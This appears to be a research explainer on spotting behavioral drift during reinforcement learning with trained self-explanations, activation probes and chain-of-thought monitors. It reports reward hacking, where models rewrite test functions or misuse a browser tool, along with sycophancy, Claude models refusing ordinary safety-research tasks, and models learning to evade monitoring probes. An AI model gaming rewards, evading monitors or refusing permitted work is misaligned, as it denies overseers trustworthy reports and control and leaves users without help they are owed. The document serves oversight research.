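# Using trained self-explanations as a monitoring signal during reinforcement learning

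## What reinforcement learning can change in a model, and three ways to notice

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a grader scores it, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, mostly to improve its mathematics, programming and conversation. The score seldom matches exactly what the developers want, so a model can learn habits that nobody intended. One proposal for catching such habits early is to train the model to report what influences its behavior, and to question it during training. Two alternatives are to read the model's internal activations and to read the reasoning text that many models write before they answer.

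### How a round of training works

A round begins with a prompt, and the model writes a response. A complete response sampled during training is called a *rollout*. A grader, which can be a set of software tests, a second model, or a formula built from users' ratings, then scores the rollout. An update adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes essentially this process for training the models in ChatGPT. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights from one point in training.

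Even a small academic run produces far more responses than anyone would read. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, for up to 400 steps. At each step they sampled 16 responses to each of 16 prompts, or 256 rollouts, for a total of up to about 100,000 responses.

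The reward can be very simple. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) examines a standard setup in which the reward for a solvable mathematics problem is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. Training maximizes the average reward over the problems in the dataset. A wrong guess and an honest "I don't know" both receive 0, but a guess has some chance of receiving 1. Guessing is therefore never worse than abstaining and is often better, even though nobody intended to teach the model to guess.

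### Habits that nobody asked for

*Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is computed instead of doing the intended task. In the coding environment that Wong and colleagues built, a response earns 0.5 if the code compiles and 3.0 if it passes the tests. But the model can pass without solving anything by redefining the function that runs the tests.

OpenAI's released models, starting with GPT-5.1, sometimes used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched the web. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues classify this "calculator hacking" as a new form of reward hacking. In ChatGPT traffic, they measured 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI tracks it among deceptive behaviors in its system card, the safety document published with GPT-5.4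 Thinking.

*Sycophancy* means shifting an answer toward what the user seems to want, against the evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, the model had done well on behavioral evaluations and users in a small trial had liked it, but some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it on April 28, three days after completing the rollout. None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, so the update passed review with a problem that users noticed within days.

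Reinforcement learning can also change how often a model refuses to answer. Shi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before reinforcement learning and 8% afterwards. When they replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for admitting ignorance on those, the rate rose to 85%. Accuracy on a standard set of solvable school problems was 85% instead of 90%. Comparing the two training runs ties the change to the reward more firmly than a before-and-after measurement could.

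The cause is usually harder to establish in released models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested models as research assistants for the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, such as work to reduce a model's self-preservation, while GPT-5 and the earlier Opus 4.1 refused much less. Sonnet 4.5 even declined to format text for the institute's own study. UK AISI's later *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported near-zero rates of such refusals in Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Neither study traced the rise or fall in refusals to reinforcement learning.

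These are all examples of *behavioral drift*, a change between checkpoints in how the model responds to the same inputs. Drift can be harmless, and it may not be noticeable in any single response. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward favored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" over outputs for the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". However, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply.

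Training data alone is not enough to predict such changes. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained on harmless examples often became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Runs that differed only in random seed ended up as much as 26 percentage points apart. The paper studied ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, not reinforcement learning, but its results are a reason to examine each checkpoint as well as the training setup.

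### Three places to look

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model how its answer to a prompt would change if a *cue* were removed. A cue is a part of the prompt that may sway the answer, such as the words "Hint: A" in a multiple-choice question. The model's reply is a *counterfactual explanation*, which anyone can check by running the model with and without the cue. Guo and colleagues used such checks to produce correct explanations, then trained the model to give them. The explanations it gives after this training are *trained self-explanations*. The tasks covered hints, moral judgments of a user's story, and refusals that depend on the role the user claims to have. The method is a candidate for monitoring because the explanations fit the model's current behavior better than the older behavior they were trained on, a finding they call introspective coupling.

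A developer can monitor a model by reading its activations instead of its words. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text, and they carry information from one layer to the next. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score, say between 0 and 1, for the presence of something like deception. Building one requires access to the model's internals and a set of labeled examples. Wong and colleagues trained their standard probes on data from outside the environment they wanted to monitor, because a developer usually won't have examples of a hack that hasn't appeared yet.

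The remaining signal is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A *chain-of-thought monitor* is a second model that reads this text for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to alter the tests. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The natural comparison is with a *transcript monitor*, a second model that judges only the visible conversation and actions. Sometimes a transcript monitor is the only option. Wong and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen3-4B without a chain of thought, so their judge could read only the responses.

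### What the verdict is for

Any of these signals can be used to flag a single bad rollout, so that somebody can inspect it or remove it from training, or to detect that a checkpoint's habits have shifted. Code that overwrites its own tests is strong evidence of a problem even in a single rollout, but one mention of a goblin or one slightly flattering answer is not. Flagging a rollout requires a correct verdict on that particular response, whereas detecting drift requires comparing averages over the same inputs, which can work even if many individual verdicts are wrong, as long as the errors stay the same from one checkpoint to the next.

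The monitor only observes training when its verdicts go solely to the people running it. If the training program subtracts a penalty for each flagged rollout, or drops flagged rollouts from the update, the model learns partly from the verdicts. This feedback can suppress a bad habit directly, but it can also teach monitor evasion, a learned change that lowers the monitor's accuracy while the habit continues.

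Developers already have to manage this boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on pre-release models for several weeks, during which it built a classifier for those environments and modified it to avoid rewarding evasion. Monitoring can also become feedback by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

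### Reading a monitor's error rates

Most monitors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score sets off an alarm. *Recall* is the share of bad cases that set off the alarm. The *false positive rate* is the share of good cases that set it off. Lowering the threshold can raise both but never lowers either.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because each comparison pairs one bad case with one good one, AUROC does not depend on how rare bad cases are. This makes it convenient for comparing monitors, but it can't be used on its own to predict how many of the alarms will be false.

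Suppose that 1% of the 256 rollouts in a training step are hacks, and that the monitor has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the rate at which Wong and colleagues set their thresholds. On average, the step then looks like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 2.05 | 0.51 | 2.56 |
| Honest rollouts | 12.67 | 240.77 | 253.44 |
| All rollouts | 14.72 | 241.28 | 256 |

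About 2 alarms are true and 13 are false, so a person who opens a flagged rollout has roughly a one-in-seven chance of finding a hack. If the training program penalizes every alarm, it punishes about six honest responses for each dishonest one. The same monitor's alarms are much more reliable when hacks are common. At 20% hacks, it would raise about 41 true alarms and 10 false ones, but by then the model has learned the hack. When the behavior is rarer, an even larger share of alarms is false. At the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, 100,000 responses would yield about 28 true alarms and 5,000 false ones.

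Yet a monitor this poor at flagging can still detect drift, because its false alarms are predictable in bulk. The share of rollouts that set it off is

alarm rate = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × hack rate.

With the figures above, a rise in hacks from 1% to 3% moves the alarm rate from 5.75% to 7.25%. Within a single step that means about 19 alarms instead of 15, and chance alone moves the count by about 4 in either direction, so nobody could tell. Over 100 steps, or 25,600 rollouts, the expected counts are 1,856 and 1,472, while chance moves each by only about 40. The shift is now unmistakable, even though most of the individual alarms are still false. (Sixteen responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the real scatter would be somewhat larger.)

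The calculation assumes that the monitor has not changed. If its false positive rate increased from 5% to 6.5% because the model had begun to write in a different style, the alarm rate would rise by the same amount with no new hacks. So someone still has to check a sample of the alarms against the model's behavior. The prompts must also be comparable, since a harder batch of problems could raise the hack rate without any change in the model.

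For prompts, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, held them fixed, and had the new model write the next reply. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Large samples can also reveal rare habits. With about 700,000 responses from real use, the researchers estimated that they could reliably find a new misbehavior if it occurred in at least roughly 0.003% of responses, or about 20 times. Their worst forecast was for calculator hacking by GPT-5.4, where they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and 35.2 occurred. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated setting and the real one.

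## The case for asking the model: trained explanations that follow its behavior

Every update during reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior, and a model that has learned to describe itself may keep giving the same description after the change. Developers could make new explanation labels at each checkpoint, but that would require running the tests that the explanations are meant to replace. The introspective coupling that Guo and colleagues found may make new labels unnecessary, since explanations followed current behavior even though the labels stayed fixed. The researchers suggest that developers could use self-explanations to monitor behavioral change with few resources throughout *post-training*, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text.

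Under the proposal, a developer would build labels once, from the starting checkpoint, and mix explanation training into the rest of the run. At every later checkpoint, they would ask the model the same few thousand questions, such as whether its answer would change if the user had not offered an opinion. If the share of "yes" answers rose, the model would probably be growing more sycophantic.

Asking a model about pairs of situations is useful for detecting habits that no single response reveals. For example, a kind verdict on a user's story may be correct, and is sycophantic only if the model would have judged the same story more harshly coming from someone else. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument that training usually scores one output at a time and so misses failures that appear only when outputs are compared. It proposes training models to be consistent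 across related inputs, and says that models' descriptions of their own behavior should match that behavior too.

### From two answers to one label

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced the recipe in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. The trained model got 83.4% of these explanations fully right, compared with 8.9% for the untrained one. But they scored every explanation against the model's behavior before training, so they could not tell whether explanations follow its behavior as it drifts.

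Each label comes from running the original model twice, once with the cue and once without. In the hint task, the prompt is a question from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, with a line such as "Hint: A" added. If the model answers A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation is that its answer would change to B without the hint. If it answers B both times, the correct explanation is that its answer would stay B. The label records only what the model did, so labeling doesn't require anyone to judge why the model did it.

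The training question then shows the model the prompt with the hint and asks how its answer would change without it. The model replies directly, with no chain of thought. Guo and colleagues train it by minimizing this loss:

loss = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ · E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

Here p stands for probabilities under the model in training, p₀ for probabilities under the original model, and E for an average over the dataset.

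The first term trains the model to explain the original model's behavior correctly. For each question q about a cue, p(e | q) is the probability the model assigns to the correct explanation e. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

The second term penalizes changes in the model's ordinary behavior. For each prompt x, it compares the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give to the possible answers y. The KL divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the original model chooses A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. If the model in training chooses A 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.09. If it chooses A 20% of the time, the divergence is about 0.83. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. It was 1 in the main experiments, and setting it to 0 removes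 the penalty.

Nothing in the loss rewards the model for describing its current behavior. A model that minimized both terms perfectly would behave like the original and describe the original's behavior. In practice, the penalty does not stop all drift, so researchers can test whether the explanations fit the original model or the current one.

### Old behavior or current behavior

Suppose that training has made the model ignore the hint from the example above, so that it now answers B both times:

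| | Answer with "Hint: A" | Answer without the hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B | It would change to B |
| Trained model | B | B | It would stay B |

If the trained model replies that its answer would stay B, it contradicts the label in its training data but correctly describes its current behavior. Guo and colleagues score each explanation against both versions of the model. An explanation matches a version only if it is right about both whether the answer would change and what the answer would be without the cue. They also measure how often the two versions behave alike, meaning that they give the same answer as each other both with and without the cue. In the example, their behavior does not match because their answers with the cue differ. A higher score against the current behavior indicates coupling.

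They ran the test on three tasks, training a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each:

- **Hints.** The data were the 14,042 questions of the MMLU test set, a tenth of which they kept for evaluation.
- **Moral judgments.** The model read 24,966 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The cue was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, that affected whether the story read as the user's own or as somebody else's.
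- **Refusals.** The model received harmless and harmful requests, and the cue was a system prompt about the user's role, for example that the user is a certified sex-education teacher. A second model judged whether each free-form response was a refusal. This makes the task harder than the others, because the explanation has to describe a whole response instead of a one-word answer.

Before explanation training, Qwen3-8B got 14–18% of the explanations right, even with a few worked examples in the prompt. After training on the hint task, about 88% of its explanations matched its current behavior and 78.5% matched its original behavior. This gap comes entirely from disputed questions, where the current and original versions behave differently and so have different correct explanations. On these questions, explanations matched the current behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments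 and 63% for refusals. The hint result also held for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

For monitoring, scores on disputed questions matter more than overall scores because the disputed questions are where behavior has drifted. Suppose that training makes a model newly sycophantic on 10% of a fixed set of questions, and that every explanation that doesn't fit the new behavior fits the old. The share of "it would change" answers would then rise by 7.9 percentage points at the hint task's score of 79%, and by 6.3 points at the refusal task's 63%, so the monitor would show the right direction of drift but understate its size.

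A model could also seem to explain itself better just because its behavior has become easier to describe, for instance if it now ignored every hint. Guo and colleagues found no such collapse. The trained model's answers remained varied, and it did well both on questions where the hint mattered and on questions where it didn't. They also trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the new behavior. It got 78.5% right, exactly the first model's score on the old behavior, so the new behavior was no easier to learn. (Whether a model can explain itself better than an outside model could is a separate question.)

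Other researchers have also found that training a model on constructed explanations makes its own explanations more accurate. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) studied two older open models on three text-classification tasks. For each text, they found the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its own prediction, then trained the model to name that word, black it out, or replace it so that the prediction would flip. An explanation passed if making the corresponding edit changed the prediction. Pass rates rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style. On sentiment classification, the larger model's pass rate for naming the word rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. Training on the correct classifications instead usually gave little or no gain, so the improvement came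 from practice in explaining. Even after training, most explanations failed in 17 of the 18 combinations.

### When explanations follow and when they don't

When Guo and colleagues turned off the penalty, the coupling vanished, and the explanations fit the model's old behavior better than its current behavior. The model also drifted much further. By the end of training, its behavior matched the original model's on about 54% of questions, compared with about 86% with the penalty on. They also tried penalty weights across five orders of magnitude. Coupling appeared at a weight of about 0.005, roughly where the drift shrank sharply, and at every higher weight they tested.

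These results suggested that a model's explanations come to follow its behavior if the training labels stay mostly true of that behavior. A label made from the original model remains true wherever the behavior it describes hasn't changed. So a model that drifts only a little learns mainly from correct descriptions of itself, even though nobody updates the labels.

To test this, the researchers made new labels at every training step, matching a chosen fraction to the model's current behavior and making the rest wrong at random. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the explanations fit the model's current behavior better than its original behavior. At 60% or below, their accuracy fell sharply for both. The model's behavior matched the original's only about half the time in every condition, so the match between labels and current behavior mattered more than closeness to the original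 model.

The labels can also come from a different model. Guo and colleagues replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with labels from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while still penalizing drift from the original Qwen. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of questions, yet in every mixture, the trained Qwen explained its own current behavior better than that of either the original Qwen or Llama. Its explanations were less accurate with Llama's labels, matching its own behavior 69% of the time, compared with 88% with Qwen's labels. If the result holds more widely, developers could reuse labels across similar models.

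This result is hard to reconcile with a general 70% threshold, because Llama's labels started well below it and Qwen's behavior did not move toward Llama's during training. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, may explain part of the discrepancy. The relabeling experiment used a rate five times higher than the others, because at the usual rate even a large share of wrong labels did little damage. The threshold therefore describes one model on one task at an unusually high learning rate, and developers should not apply it to other runs.

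A separate comparison of six learning rates contradicts the hypothesis more directly. At the lowest rate, the model drifted least from the behavior its labels described, yet there was no coupling. Higher rates produced more drift, which should have weakened coupling. Instead, the gap in favor of current behavior widened, because explanations became less accurate overall but their accuracy about the old behavior fell faster. Guo and colleagues present this as counter-evidence and do not explain it.

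Coupling also depends on the training method. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by training small added matrices instead of all the weights, and its rank sets how much those matrices can change the model. On the hint task, coupling was absent up to rank 80, appeared at rank 96 and increased from there up to rank 256. Behavior drifted at every rank, so a lack of drift can't explain why coupling was absent at low ranks.

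A developer therefore can't tell from the amount of drift whether a model's explanations are following it. To find out, they would have to run a sample of prompts with and without the cue at each checkpoint and compare the results with what the model reports.

### Do the report and the answer share a cause?

A model could give accurate explanations without drawing on whatever produces its answers, by learning which explanations tend to go with which kinds of questions. To look for a closer connection, Guo and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran the model on one prompt, copied its activation at a particular layer and word, and inserted it into a run on another prompt. If the second output moves toward the first, the copied activation carried information that mattered for the output.

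They chose pairs of prompts with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one prompt but not to the other. They then made each copy twice, once while the model was answering the question and once while it was explaining how the hint affected its answer. They measured the effect as

effect = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score),

where the source is the prompt that supplies the activation, the target is the prompt that receives it, and the scores are the model's raw preferences for an output. An effect of 0 means that the copy changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the output became the same as for the source.

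Each combination of layer and word thus has one effect on the answer and another on the explanation. In the model trained with the penalty, these effects were closely correlated, at r = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. Some overlap might arise in any model because the explanation question contains the whole original prompt, so comparing the models is more informative than the 0.89 alone. The comparison suggests that the model trained with the penalty explains its answers using much of the same internal information it uses to produce them.

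The evidence is weaker when the model has to work out what it would answer without the hint while the hint is still in the prompt. In this test, the answer and the explanation moved together only when patching from prompts where the hint mattered to prompts where it didn't, and the largest effects were about half as big. Guo and colleagues could not explain the asymmetry, and they note that this version of the test is noisier.

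Work on simpler self-reports shows that a report can be accurate without depending on the internal value it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report numbers from their own internals, such as how active a particular neuron was. After ordinary training on correct values, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers overwrote a value while a model was running, many reports did not reflect the change. For neurons in later layers, at words further back from the question, the reports tracked the altered values no better than chance. The models had evidently been estimating the numbers from something correlated with them, which the researchers call *causal bypass*. Training on overwritten values as well largely fixed the problem and made ordinary reports more accurate, especially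 on text unlike the training data.

A self-explanation monitor with the same flaw would work only while new training preserved the usual relationship between prompts and behavior, so it would be most likely to fail when behavior changed in an unfamiliar way. Tang and colleagues did not test explanations of cues. The patching results are evidence against a complete bypass on the hint task, but there are no such results for moral judgments or refusals.

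### Behavior that the labels never covered

All the drift described so far was a side effect of explanation training. For monitoring, explanations must also follow drift caused by other training that runs at the same time and has no explanation labels. Guo and colleagues built two sets of experiments to imitate this situation.

In one experiment, researchers invented science questions full of made-up terms, so that no model could already know the answers. One asks for the "microphase" of a "sorvian crystal specimen." They trained Qwen3-8B to give particular answers to these questions, but trained it to explain its behavior only on real MMLU questions. It then explained its behavior on the invented questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A model that received the same explanation training but was not trained on the invented questions predicted this behavior only at chance level. So the explanations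 must have drawn on something the first model acquired while learning the new answers.

On further invented questions that appeared in neither kind of training, 79.8% of the model's explanations were correct. The model nearly always followed the hint on these questions, so it could do well at predicting whether its answer would change even with little information about its own behavior. But a correct explanation also had to name the answer the model would have given without the hint. Those answers were spread almost evenly over the four options, so a blind guess would have been right about a quarter of the time.

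The other experiments changed behavior that the explanations already covered. Alongside explanation training on hints, the researchers added either real chatbot conversations or warm, empathetic replies, a kind of data known to make models more sycophantic. Alongside explanation training on refusals, they added either general web text or harmful requests paired with blunt refusals. All four additions measurably changed behavior, even with the penalty on.

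In all four runs, the model's explanations fit its current behavior better than its original behavior. They also fit its current behavior better than did the explanations of a comparison model that had received only the explanation training. This comparison matters because much of the behavior had not changed, so a model could score well by explaining only the unchanged part. If the added data had changed the behavior but not the explanations, the comparison model's explanations should have fit about as well. These results are the best support for the monitoring proposal because the developer supplied no information about how the added data would affect the model.

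### The distance from a real training run

Guo and colleagues changed the model's behavior with supervised training, in which the model imitates fixed texts. In reinforcement learning, the reward may favor misbehavior that an accurate report would expose. The researchers did not test their method under such a reward, and they say it is not yet known whether explanations stay faithful if a model learns to deceive.

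Explanation training also continued throughout all of their runs, so the model kept practicing explanation while its behavior changed. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had earlier separated the two stages in *Looking Inward*. They first trained GPT-4o to predict simple properties of its own answers, such as the second character, then changed its behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further practice at self-prediction. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. The predictions had shifted toward the new behavior, but nearly two-thirds were wrong about it. This suggests that a developer should continue explanation training during the run instead of doing it once at the start. Models in that study also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as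 the sentiment of a movie review they would write, and reinforcement learning rollouts are often long.

In all of Guo and colleagues' tasks, the question names the cue, so a developer can ask about an influence they already suspect, such as users' opinions, but not about one nobody has thought of. *Self-CTRL* (2026), by Pres, Ruis and colleagues, uses less specific questions. They name only a category of requests, such as those that try to elicit hate speech, and ask the model to state what it will produce, what it won't, and under what conditions. They train these statements by reinforcement learning. The model proposes several rules, model judges score how well each one agrees with one of its actual responses, and training favors the rules that score higher. On new requests, an outside model using the rules could predict refusals 92% of the time, up from 36%. Because the score depends on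 the model's current responses, there are no fixed labels to go out of date. However, the reward here trained the explanations, whereas in a monitored run it would change the behavior.

Another limit is that each model in the coupling experiments learned to explain only one kind of behavior, though broader training seems possible. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI agent to find odd responses in real conversations and test what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min," but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b." The researchers turned such tests into about 37,000 yes-or-no questions and trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change its own behavior.

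The skill carried over to tests with users' opinions and hints, which the training had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" nearly every time it was asked whether one of these had swayed it. Afterwards, it correctly said "yes" in 82% of the cases where a user's stated opinion had swayed its judgment of a story, and wrongly in 9% of the cases where it hadn't. For hints on exam questions, the figures were 83% and 53%. A much larger Qwen model said "yes" too rarely, recognizing only 11% of the cases in which an opinion had swayed it. These biases make it risky to treat the share of "yes" answers as the actual rate of sycophancy or to compare that share across tasks. Tracking it on one task over time is safer, provided the bias stays constant.

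Karvonen and colleagues also suggest teaching a model to answer questions about itself after all other training is complete, which would keep the labels from going stale. This could work because their KL penalty kept the model's ordinary behavior almost unchanged while it learned the skill. It would help developers audit a finished model, but it would give no warning while the model's habits were forming.

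Explanation training may also have side effects. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on explanations about refusals mixed with general web text, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 87.3% to 82.6%, and its truthfulness score fell from 54.5% to 47.8%. The losses were much smaller when they mixed explanations about hints with chatbot conversations. They did not separate the effect of the explanation training from the effect of the added text.

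Finally, the method needs a starting model whose behavior varies. If a cue almost never changes the answer, nearly every label is "it would not change," and the model can do well by always giving that explanation. This happened in part of the refusal task, where very few examples had the label "it would change to a refusal" and the trained model never learned to give that explanation. A developer would need that explanation if a later checkpoint began to comply with harmful requests only because of the role a user claimed to have.

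## The case for reading activations

A model can describe its own behavior only if training has taught it how, and a developer who relies on the description has to trust it. Supporters of activation monitoring prefer not to depend on such descriptions. A probe reads numbers that the model must compute anyway to respond, so the model doesn't have to answer questions or cooperate. The probe can also score every *token*, a word or piece of a word, as the model writes it. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) argue in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* that this gives an earlier warning than a judge that has to wait for the finished response.

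The argument that probes don't need the model's cooperation is strongest when they are used only for monitoring. Wong and colleagues found that models learned to evade probes whose outputs lowered their reward, although Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, could usually recover the signal by fitting a new probe.

### From activations to an alarm

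To build a linear probe, a developer collects responses labeled good or bad, runs them through the model, and records each token's activation, h, at one layer. The developer then fits a list of weights, w, with one weight for each number in h, and a constant, b, so that the score is close to 1 for bad responses and close to 0 for good ones:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w · h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, so a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score depends on how far the activation lies along it.

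A simpler method needs no fitting and sets w to the average activation on bad responses minus the average on good ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that these difference-in-means probes detect reward hacking easily. Both kinds of probe take little compute to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes outperform language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

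The monitor also needs a rule for combining the scores of the tokens in a response. If 8 tokens out of 600 contain a hack and score 0.95, while the rest score 0.05, the average is only 0.06, which is too low to reveal the hack. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by averaging only the eight highest scores.

Finally, the developer scores a fresh set of good responses and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, say 5%, exceeds it. This is unreliable when the set is small. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold based on 100 good examples from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, was supposed to keep the false positive rate below 10%, but the rate on test data was 18.7%. For a dataset with 23 good examples, the method set no threshold. Even if a probe raised no alarms on all 23, that would be weak evidence of a low false positive rate,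 because a probe with a true rate of 10% would do the same about one time in eleven.

### Probes on models that hack

Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned two copies each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B, one on ordinary instructions and the other on example responses that game an evaluation. They passed activations from the last four layers through *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that re-express each activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. They then trained a linear classifier to use these features to distinguish the two copies.

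They tested the monitor on further copies whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacks, and treated GPT-4o's judgments of the responses as correct. They report *F1*, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are true and is 1 for a perfect monitor. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on these mixed copies. On the copies trained only on hacks, it was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Falcon and 0.96 for Llama. When the models reasoned before answering, the signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning but late in Qwen's, so whether the monitor gives the promised early warning depends on the model.

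These figures are hard to interpret as detection rates. F1 rises when hacks are common: if 80% of responses are hacks, a monitor that flags everything scores 0.89. The classifier's labels recorded which copy wrote a response, not whether that response was a hack, so it may have learned other differences between the copies. The models had also learned to hack from a dataset of examples, not by finding a flaw in a reward. (An appendix names GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, as the fine-tuning method, but the hacks still came from the dataset.)

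*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) studies a setting much closer to that of a developer watching a training run. The researchers started with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which effectively never hacked. A second version, trained for 360 steps with reinforcement learning in a coding environment with exploitable tests, hacked often. They built their monitor without using the second version. Another language model wrote sample reasoning and code in which a model exploits the tests, considers an exploit but rejects it, or never considers one. The researchers ran these samples through the starting model and trained the monitor on the resulting activations. Unlike a linear probe, the monitor uses the activations at all earlier tokens as well as the current one.

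Without retraining, the monitor distinguished hacking tokens from other tokens in the later model's responses with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged every hacked response among the 553 tested and raised 14 false alarms, but ten of those responses contained exploit-related reasoning that the labeling rules had missed because they checked only the final answer. A linear probe trained on the same data did worse. However, the researchers already knew the environment's exploits, and the sample texts covered them. The result shows that a monitor can be ready before a hack becomes common if someone has anticipated the hack.

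Jiang and colleagues compared ordinary probes with a hybrid of asking and reading. They prompted Qwen3-8B to take shortcuts on programming problems, such as rewriting the tests. For the hybrid, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes" to the conversation, then probed the activations at the end of that answer. The model never got to choose its reply. On finished responses, the hybrid scored 0.990 and an ordinary probe 0.987. With a quarter of the response still to come, the ordinary probe was ahead, at 0.949 to 0.902. (These AUROCs compare responses to the same problem, so a probe can't score well just by recognizing problems that invite cheating.)

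### When the output is enough

A probe adds little if a short program can find the same hacks in the output. A short program could do so in a small experiment that used GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt, to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic. A planted bug made the grader also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model began to exploit the bug only after the experimenter lengthened the problems, printed the wrong number in the prompt and included an example of copying it. The hack rate then rose from 0 to 100% in about five training steps.

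A linear probe detected the hacks with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt caught every one. Before the model started writing, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, close to chance, so it gave no early warning. The experimenter then changed the grader to require several lines of working, hoping for a better-disguised hack. The model didn't learn one and improved at arithmetic instead. The experiment used a single tiny model on an artificial task, but it illustrates a general difficulty. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the hacks that a model already produces, and the obvious ones may appear first.

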